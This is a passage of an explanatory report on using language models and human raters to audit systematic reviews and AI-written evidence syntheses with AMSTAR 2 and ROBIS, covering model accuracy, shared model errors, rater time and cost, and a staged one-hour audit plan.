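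The researchers split or reworded such items and dropped four others. Kappa between GPT-5 mini and the human raters rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on the original set of studies, and was 0.67 and 0.72 on two new topics. Dropping difficult items probably explains part of the improvement, but a team could still split AMSTAR 2 items in the same way. For item 4, it could ask the model separately whether the authors searched two databases, whether they gave keywords or a full strategy, and whether they justified each restriction. Software could then check whether the answers meet the criteria for "partial yes".

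### Results with newer models

Most of the models in these tests were several generations old by December 2026. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* (Lloyd, Del Sol Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4, to rate all 220 of its included reviews with AMSTAR 2 in October 2025. The model also received any available protocols and supplements. Two people checked 25 randomly chosen reviews and judged 371 of 384 answers (96.6%) correct. If errors are independent, a model with that accuracy would get all seven critical items right in about 78% of reviews.

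This figure may be too high. Lloyd and colleagues don't make clear whether the two people answered the items themselves before seeing the model's answers. They also refined the prompt to make it more accurate, which would inflate the figure if they used any of the 25 reviews to do so.

The accuracy figure also depends on how the checkers interpreted the items. The model failed 209 of the 220 reviews on item 13, which asks whether authors considered bias in the primary studies when interpreting their results. Human raters failed 76% of the urology reviews on that item but only 12% of the heart failure reviews described earlier. This gap probably reflects different interpretations as well as different reviews, so a model can match one team's interpretation closely and still disagree with another team.

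| Source | Model | Tool | Reviews compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woelfle and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | AMSTAR | 112 | 74% |
| Forero and colleagues | Gemini | AMSTAR 2 | 20 | 70% |
| Forero and colleagues | Gemini | ROBIS | 20 | 58% |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4, simple prompt | AMSTAR 2 | 114 | 75% |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4, detailed prompt | AMSTAR 2, critical items | 114 | About 92% |
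| Marques-Cruz and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 27 yes-or-no items | 100 | 96.5% |
| Lloyd and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | AMSTAR 2 | 25 | 96.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. No comparable result with a newer model exists for ROBIS. The closest evidence is Huang and colleagues' test with RoB 2, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rules throughout in only 45% of assessments.

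The WISEST project is building a dedicated tool for AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS. Its principal investigator is Carole Lunny, who also led the study of 200 reviews. *The WISEST AI Project*, by Bagheri, Kanjii and colleagues, describes software that retrieves the passages most relevant to each item, using a model trained to rank them. Volunteers are rating 1,000 reviews to provide the training data, and had finished or started 486 at the time of that report. A later project page, *WISEST (WhIch Systematic Evidence Synthesis is besT)*, describes a generative model that explains each decision, along with a public website. Neither source reports the tool's accuracy. The tool's training data will contain some of the volunteers' errors.

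Few tools of this kind are ready for routine use. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026) identified 12 tools in studies published up to February 2025. Most were for randomised trials, and half were still experimental.

### When one model audits another

The tests above used published reviews, presumably nearly all written by people. An AI synthesis adds the risk that the model drafting the ratings will overlook the same things as the model that wrote the synthesis. If the synthesis left tai chi out of its search, for example, the model rating it may not flag the omission.

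Some evidence suggests that different models make the same mistakes. Woelfle and colleagues combined nine sets of answers from five models from three companies. All nine agreed on 194 AMSTAR answers, of which 21 (11%) were wrong. If the five models had made independent errors at their usual rates, only about 5% of these answers would have been wrong. The surgeons' answers may be the wrong ones in some of the 21 cases, and some items may be hard for everyone. In Huang and colleagues' test, eight of the ten models contradicted themselves most often in the same domain, which covers departures from the planned treatment.

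Using a drafting model from a different company is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make the errors independent. The team should also compare the drafts with answers that people reached without help from a model. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro models were 83% accurate at judging risk of bias in primary studies, better than people. But the reference answers came partly from GPT, so a mistake that GPT made both times could count as correct.

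A model might also be too generous to text that resembles its own. The leniency that Forero and colleagues found is only indirect evidence of this, because it could apply to any text. To test for favouritism, a team could have two models write 20 syntheses each, then have both models and an expert rate all 40 without knowing which model wrote each one. A model that favours similar text would give higher ratings than the expert mainly to its own syntheses, while a model that is lenient in general would do so for both sets.

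A generally lenient drafting model would be a problem even if it showed no favouritism, so the team should instruct it to answer "no" when the log doesn't support a claim about methods.

Finally, people may accept a wrong answer because the model's reason is fluent and the quotation is real. None of these studies compared people who saw a draft with people who didn't, so the size of this effect on AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS ratings is unknown. Claude 3 Opus was wrong on 26% of AMSTAR items. If a person accepted 80% of those errors and changed none of the correct answers, they would be wrong on 21% of items, compared with 11% for a surgeon working alone. To match the surgeon, they would have to catch at least 58% of the model's errors.

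Lloyd and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on only 3.4% of items. With a model that accurate, a person could accept every answer and still do better than the surgeon. But if their checkers saw the model's answers first, they may have deferred to them and missed some errors, making the reported rate too low.

The safest approach is for the person to answer each item before seeing the model's draft, as the surgeons did. This loses much of the time the draft would save, so a team might require it only for the critical items.

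The team can also test the process by planting flaws in a review. It could take a review that passes items 5 and 7, change "two authors screened the records" to "one author", and delete the list of excluded studies. The model should change its answers to those two items and no others. Because the team made the changes, it knows the right answers without relying on experts to agree.

To test the person checking the drafts, the team can put wrong answers into some of them, each with a plausible reason and a genuine quotation. If there are ten planted answers, someone who usually accepts 30% of wrong answers would catch all ten only about 3% of the time, and someone who accepts 25% would do so about 6% of the time, so a perfect score is encouraging but not conclusive. The team must correct the planted answers before reporting any ratings.

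## Planning an audit within a fixed budget

Published averages for one AMSTAR 2 assessment range from 14 to 51 minutes, so the estimated time for an audit depends heavily on which study the planner uses. These times all come from assessments of conventional systematic reviews, and times for AI syntheses could differ.

### How long an assessment takes

| Source | Raters and reviews | AMSTAR 2 | ROBIS |
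|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 3 raters, up to 16 reviews each | Mean 14.3 minutes | Mean 24.4 minutes |
| Pieper and colleagues | 4 raters, 30 reviews | Mean 18 minutes | Mean 16 minutes |
| Gates and colleagues | 6 raters, 30 reviews | Median 19.7 minutes | Median 28.7 minutes |
| Lunny and colleagues | 14 raters, 61 reviews | Median 51 minutes | Median 64 minutes |

In *Quality and risk of bias appraisals of systematic reviews are inconsistent*, pairs of raters needed a median of 4.6 minutes to agree on their AMSTAR 2 answers and 10.9 minutes to agree on their ROBIS answers.

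The times differ partly because some raters write down much more than others. Lunny and colleagues' raters copied a quotation for every answer and explained their reasoning. In Perry and colleagues' study, one rater copied evidence into the ROBIS form, as its guidance recommends, and took 43 minutes on average. The other two wrote brief notes and took 14 and 16 minutes. The rater who took 43 minutes had helped develop ROBIS and was the fastest of the three on AMSTAR 2, at 11 minutes, so inexperience can't explain the difference.

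The order in which raters use the tools also affects how long each takes. Lunny and colleagues asked raters to alternate which tool they used first. AMSTAR 2 took a median of 51 minutes when used first and 15 when used after ROBIS, while ROBIS took 64 minutes first and 53 after AMSTAR 2. A team that wants both ratings would probably save time by starting with ROBIS, since the medians add up to 79 minutes in that order and 104 in the other. Pieper and colleagues always used ROBIS second, so their figure of 16 minutes may be too low for ROBIS alone. They also found large differences between raters.

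Reading time is harder to account for. Lunny and colleagues excluded it from their own figures. They write in their discussion that the other three studies included it, but they write in their introduction that the published times leave it out. A planner therefore can't be sure whether 19.7 minutes covers a whole audit or only filling in the form.

Raters get faster with practice. In Lunny and colleagues' study, times levelled off after about five assessments with AMSTAR 2 and about 12 with ROBIS. The longest times came from two raters who had completed no more than three assessments and barely knew the tools. At the median time per assessment, a rater needs at least four hours of practice to reach that point with AMSTAR 2 and 13 with ROBIS. These estimates are rough because only 14 of the 27 raters reported times, one of them supplied data for 22 reviews, and raters could see one another's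 times.

### What 1,000 audits would cost

Suppose a team wants two people to rate each of 1,000 AI syntheses with AMSTAR 2 and give a quotation for every answer. At 51 minutes per rater, each synthesis takes 102 person-minutes and the full set takes 1,700 person-hours, not counting reading or discussion.

People already paid to evaluate AI output are a plausible source of raters. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collects advertisements from AI training platforms, gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026. At that rate, 1,700 hours would cost $85,000.

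A fuller estimate includes 30 minutes for each rater to read the synthesis and 4.6 minutes for the pair to settle their answers. Each synthesis then takes 171 person-minutes, so 1,000 syntheses take about 2,850 hours and cost $143,000. If Gates and colleagues' times apply and already include reading, the same work takes 810 hours and costs $40,500. Much of the difference may come from writing down evidence, which lets somebody else check the ratings later.

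Pay is uncertain too. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median advertised rates for medicine and nursing work from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another. A team would also have to pay for recruitment and management.

Suppose each rater's training consists of a one-hour introduction and five practice audits, which take 81 minutes each, including reading. That takes 7.75 hours and costs $388 per rater. An expert who spends half an hour on feedback for each practice audit adds 2.5 hours. AITraining.jobs' *Business Professionals*, a job advertisement, lists median pay of $80 an hour for law, medicine and finance roles, so the feedback adds $200 per rater. Training ten raters costs about $5,900, or 4% of the fuller estimate for 1,000 syntheses. For an audit of only 20 syntheses by one pair, training would cost $1,175 and the audits about $2,850.

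Other evaluation projects train raters for roughly this long or less. For *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts attended a two-hour session with five practice cases and a calibration round. But they already had at least three years' experience in the field, which non-expert raters would lack.

### How long people spend judging AI answers

Developers use human judgements of AI answers to train and test models. The people making these judgements often have much less time per document than an audit would need.

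A recent example from training is *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Sixteen raters, all with at least a master's degree, chose the better of two deep research reports. Their instructions encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the researchers flagged any comparison completed in under three minutes. One of the four qualities they judged was completeness, including whether a report omitted evidence a knowledgeable reader would expect. That is too little time to repeat a literature search, so a model trained on such judgements may face little penalty for leaving out studies the raters didn't already know about.

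Researchers who test systems often allow more time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts an average of $31 an hour to read and rank three research reports, which took 45 to 50 minutes. When the experts also judged each report's coverage, relevance and citations separately, the task took 90 minutes.

When experts ranked reports by overall preference on questions near their own field, their choices matched an automated coverage score only 25% of the time. The match rose to 58% when they took the extra time to rate coverage directly. An auditor who saves time by asking only for an overall impression may therefore learn little about completeness.

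Spending more time doesn't guarantee that experts will agree. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 55% of overall comparisons, although this counts it as disagreement when one expert called a tie and another had a preference. Experts comparing pieces of professional work in *GDPval* (2025) spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. In the agent evaluation study, experts took 68 minutes per case.

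Shorter documents take less time. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people rated pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities in a median of 5.2 minutes, with individual medians ranging from under two minutes to seven. The researchers thought that extensive practice in literary analysis could explain fast but steady work, so an unusually short time is a reason to check a rater's answers, not to discard them.

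*Remote Labor Index* (2025) limited evaluators to 20 minutes per project. The researchers found this ample because AI work often had glaring errors, but they expected evaluation to take longer as the work improved. Audits of AI syntheses will probably also take longer as the syntheses improve, since a missing trial takes longer to find than an invented one.

Some earlier commercial checking was much more rushed. In 2023, people who checked answers from Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

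### Cheaper designs

The table gives the cost of one rater at $50 an hour, without reading time.

| Design | Average time per synthesis | Cost for 1,000 | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 AMSTAR 2 items | 51 minutes | $42,500 | – |
| Seven critical items only | 22 minutes | $18,700 | The difference between high and moderate ratings |
| Critical items, stopping at two flaws | 14 minutes | $12,000 | A full list of critical flaws |
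| All 16 items for a random 100 syntheses | 5 minutes | $4,250 | Any verdict on the other 900 |

The estimate of 22 minutes for the critical items is based on Lunny and colleagues' average of 3.2 minutes per item. They didn't time items separately, and the critical ones may take longer because several combine many requirements. If the critical items averaged five minutes each, the total would be 35 minutes. Rating only the critical items loses little information about poor reviews. Lunny and colleagues rated most of their sample low or critically low, and the critical items alone would nearly always have given the same rating. The team would still lose useful details, such as who funded the primary studies.

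Raters can save more time by stopping at the second critical flaw, because two are enough to fix the rating at critically low. The 14-minute estimate assumes that raters answer an average of three items for the 62.5% of reviews that Lunny and colleagues rated critically low, and all seven for the rest. Raters can stop sooner if they begin with the items that reviews fail most often, usually items 2 and 7.

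Stopping as soon as two flaws are found can defeat the purpose of auditing an AI synthesis. Most chat answers fail items 2 and 7, so the rater would finish in six minutes without looking at the evidence or the conclusion. A better rule is to stop only when two flaws are evident from the text, or from a contradiction between the text and the log, and a second person has confirmed both. Flaws that reflect missing information would still count towards the rating but wouldn't end the audit.

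A random sample is the cheapest way to estimate how often a system produces faulty syntheses. If raters find faults in 30 of 100 syntheses, the 95% interval for the whole set is about 22% to 40%. That interval doesn't account for rater error. If raters wrongly fail 10% of sound syntheses and pass 10% of faulty ones, they will report 30% when the true share is 25%. Random samples can also easily miss rare problems. If ten of 1,000 syntheses contain an invented trial, a sample of 100 has a 35% chance of missing all ten.

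A team could also have a non-expert answer most items and send the rest to an expert, but this can cost more than using the expert alone because both people have to read the synthesis. Seven of the 16 AMSTAR 2 items (4, 9 and 11 to 15) depend mainly on knowledge of the subject, study design or statistics, so the expert would answer those. At $80 an hour for the expert and $50 for the non-expert, answering the items costs about $54 per synthesis if they are divided and $68 if the expert answers them all. Adding 30 minutes of reading per person raises these costs to $119 and $108.

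The arrangement therefore saves money only if the expert can work from passages the non-expert has copied out, in which case the expert won't see anything the non-expert overlooked. It can still be worthwhile when experts are scarce, because it cuts the expert's time from 81 minutes to 52, even including reading.

The expert should know the specific topic, as Kolaski and colleagues advise for ROBIS. Hwang and colleagues found a related reason for this. When experts disagreed with a model about which passages were relevant, they were shown the model's explanation. Experts judging questions near their field switched to the model's answer more often than those judging questions they had written about their own specialities.

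### What extra raters add

Suppose a rater must decide whether a synthesis is acceptable and is right 70% of the time. If three such raters make independent errors, a majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Five raters reach 84%. Going from one rater to five therefore removes almost half the errors at five times the cost.

Adding raters improves a majority vote less when the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose one synthesis in five misleads every rater, for instance because it describes a thorough search that never happened. Raters who are right 70% of the time overall must be right about 88% of the time on the rest. The majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many raters vote.

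| Raters | Independent errors | One synthesis in five fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |

Majority voting can also reduce accuracy. If each rater is right only 40% of the time on a difficult item, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. Items that novices usually get wrong therefore need clearer decision rules or an expert rather than more novices.

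For yes-or-no decisions, a team can get the same answer as a majority vote of three raters by using the third rater only when the first two disagree. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of these decisions, so each decision needs 2.42 raters on average instead of three.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* used at least three raters for each pair of reports. The researchers discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth person voted. Discarding them is reasonable for training data, but an auditor can't discard a difficult synthesis that somebody plans to use. An audit team could copy the researchers' check on rater accuracy. They mixed pairs with known answers into every batch, as 5% of the total, and retrained anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 80%.

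### A staged plan for 60 person-minutes

This proposed one-hour plan is based on the evidence above but has not been tested. It is for a synthesis of up to about ten pages, without a meta-analysis, on a question that a recent systematic review has already covered. The auditor spends most of the hour on missing studies, misused citations and the conclusion, because a standard AMSTAR 2 rating would often reflect only missing information about methods.

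Some work happens before the hour begins. A methodologist writes the decision rules and prepares the list of known trials, which the team can reuse for every synthesis on the same question. Software looks up every citation and flags any it can't find. A language model drafts answers to the critical items, with quotations, but the first rater doesn't see them yet.

| Step | Who | Minutes | What to record | When to stop or escalate |
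|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the summary, methods and conclusion | First rater | 8 | The question answered, the main conclusion and the number of studies | Stop if the synthesis answers a different question |
| 2. Open five citations, starting with any that the software flagged | First rater | 10 | Whether each study exists and supports the sentence that cites it | Stop if a study doesn't exist and the second rater confirms this |
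| 3. Compare the included trials with the known list | First rater | 12 | Trials found and missing, with the size and result of each missing trial | Send any important omission to the expert |
| 4. Answer AMSTAR 2 items 2, 4, 7, 9 and 13, then look at the model's draft | First rater | 16 | An answer, a quotation and a basis: not reported, visible or contradicted | Send visible or contradicted flaws, and disagreements with the model, to the second rater |
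| 5. Recheck up to two of those items without seeing the earlier answers | Second rater | 7 | A separate answer and quotation | Stop if two visible or contradicted critical flaws are confirmed; request a full audit if more than two items need rechecking |
| 6. Judge the missing trials and the conclusion | Topic expert | 7 | Whether the omissions could change the answer, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence | Request a full audit if the expert can't tell and the decision is important |

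The time for steps 4 and 5 is based on Lunny and colleagues' average of 3.2 minutes per item. The other times are guesses, so a team should time a few trial audits and adjust them. If a synthesis includes a meta-analysis, items 11 and 15 also apply and should go to the expert. They add about six minutes, which the team can recover by opening two citations instead of five.

An auditor who stops early because of a fault should report the fault and the steps not completed. Otherwise, a reader might assume the auditor checked the whole synthesis and found only one problem.

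The one-page answer about balance classes from an earlier section illustrates the plan. Suppose all nine citations are real, and the five that the first rater opens support the text. The known list has 14 trials with 4,200 participants, and the synthesis includes seven of those trials, with 2,300 participants. The first rater gives the same AMSTAR 2 answers as before, and the second rater confirms the visible flaw in item 13.

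The expert then sees that falls dropped by an average of 30% in the seven included trials but only 12% in the seven missing ones. The average for all 14, weighted by number of participants, is about 22%. The auditor can report that the synthesis missed half the known trials, overstated the benefit and did not address weaknesses in its evidence.

At the rates used above, the hour spent on each synthesis costs about $54, compared with $143 for two people to read the synthesis and answer all 16 AMSTAR 2 items. The team also needs time for full audits, which take 171 person-minutes each. If one synthesis in ten needs a full audit, the average rises from 60 to 77 person-minutes per synthesis. A team with 1,000 person-hours could then audit about 780 syntheses, or more if early stops save enough time.

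Before relying on the cheaper, staged plan, the team could apply both it and a full expert audit to the same 40 syntheses, 20 of them with planted faults. If the staged plan missed six of the faulty syntheses and the full audit missed five, the staged plan would look promising, though 20 cases are too few to show that the two are equally good. The team should also count how many sound syntheses each method failed.
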